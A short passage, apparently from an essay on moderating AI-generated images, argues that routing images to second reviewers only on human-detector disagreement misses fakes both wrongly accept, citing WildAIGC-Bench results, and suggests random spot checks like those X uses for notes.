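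Routing by disagreement has a similar weakness, because people and detectors can agree on the same wrong answer. For more than a third of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench, most of the systems classified the image as real. If the person who saw such an image also thought it was real, there would be no disagreement to send it to a second reviewer. Random checks would show how often this happens. X already shows some notes to randomly chosen users to get less biased ratings. It could do the same with a small share of the images that no one has questioned, though this would leave fewer ratings for notes.
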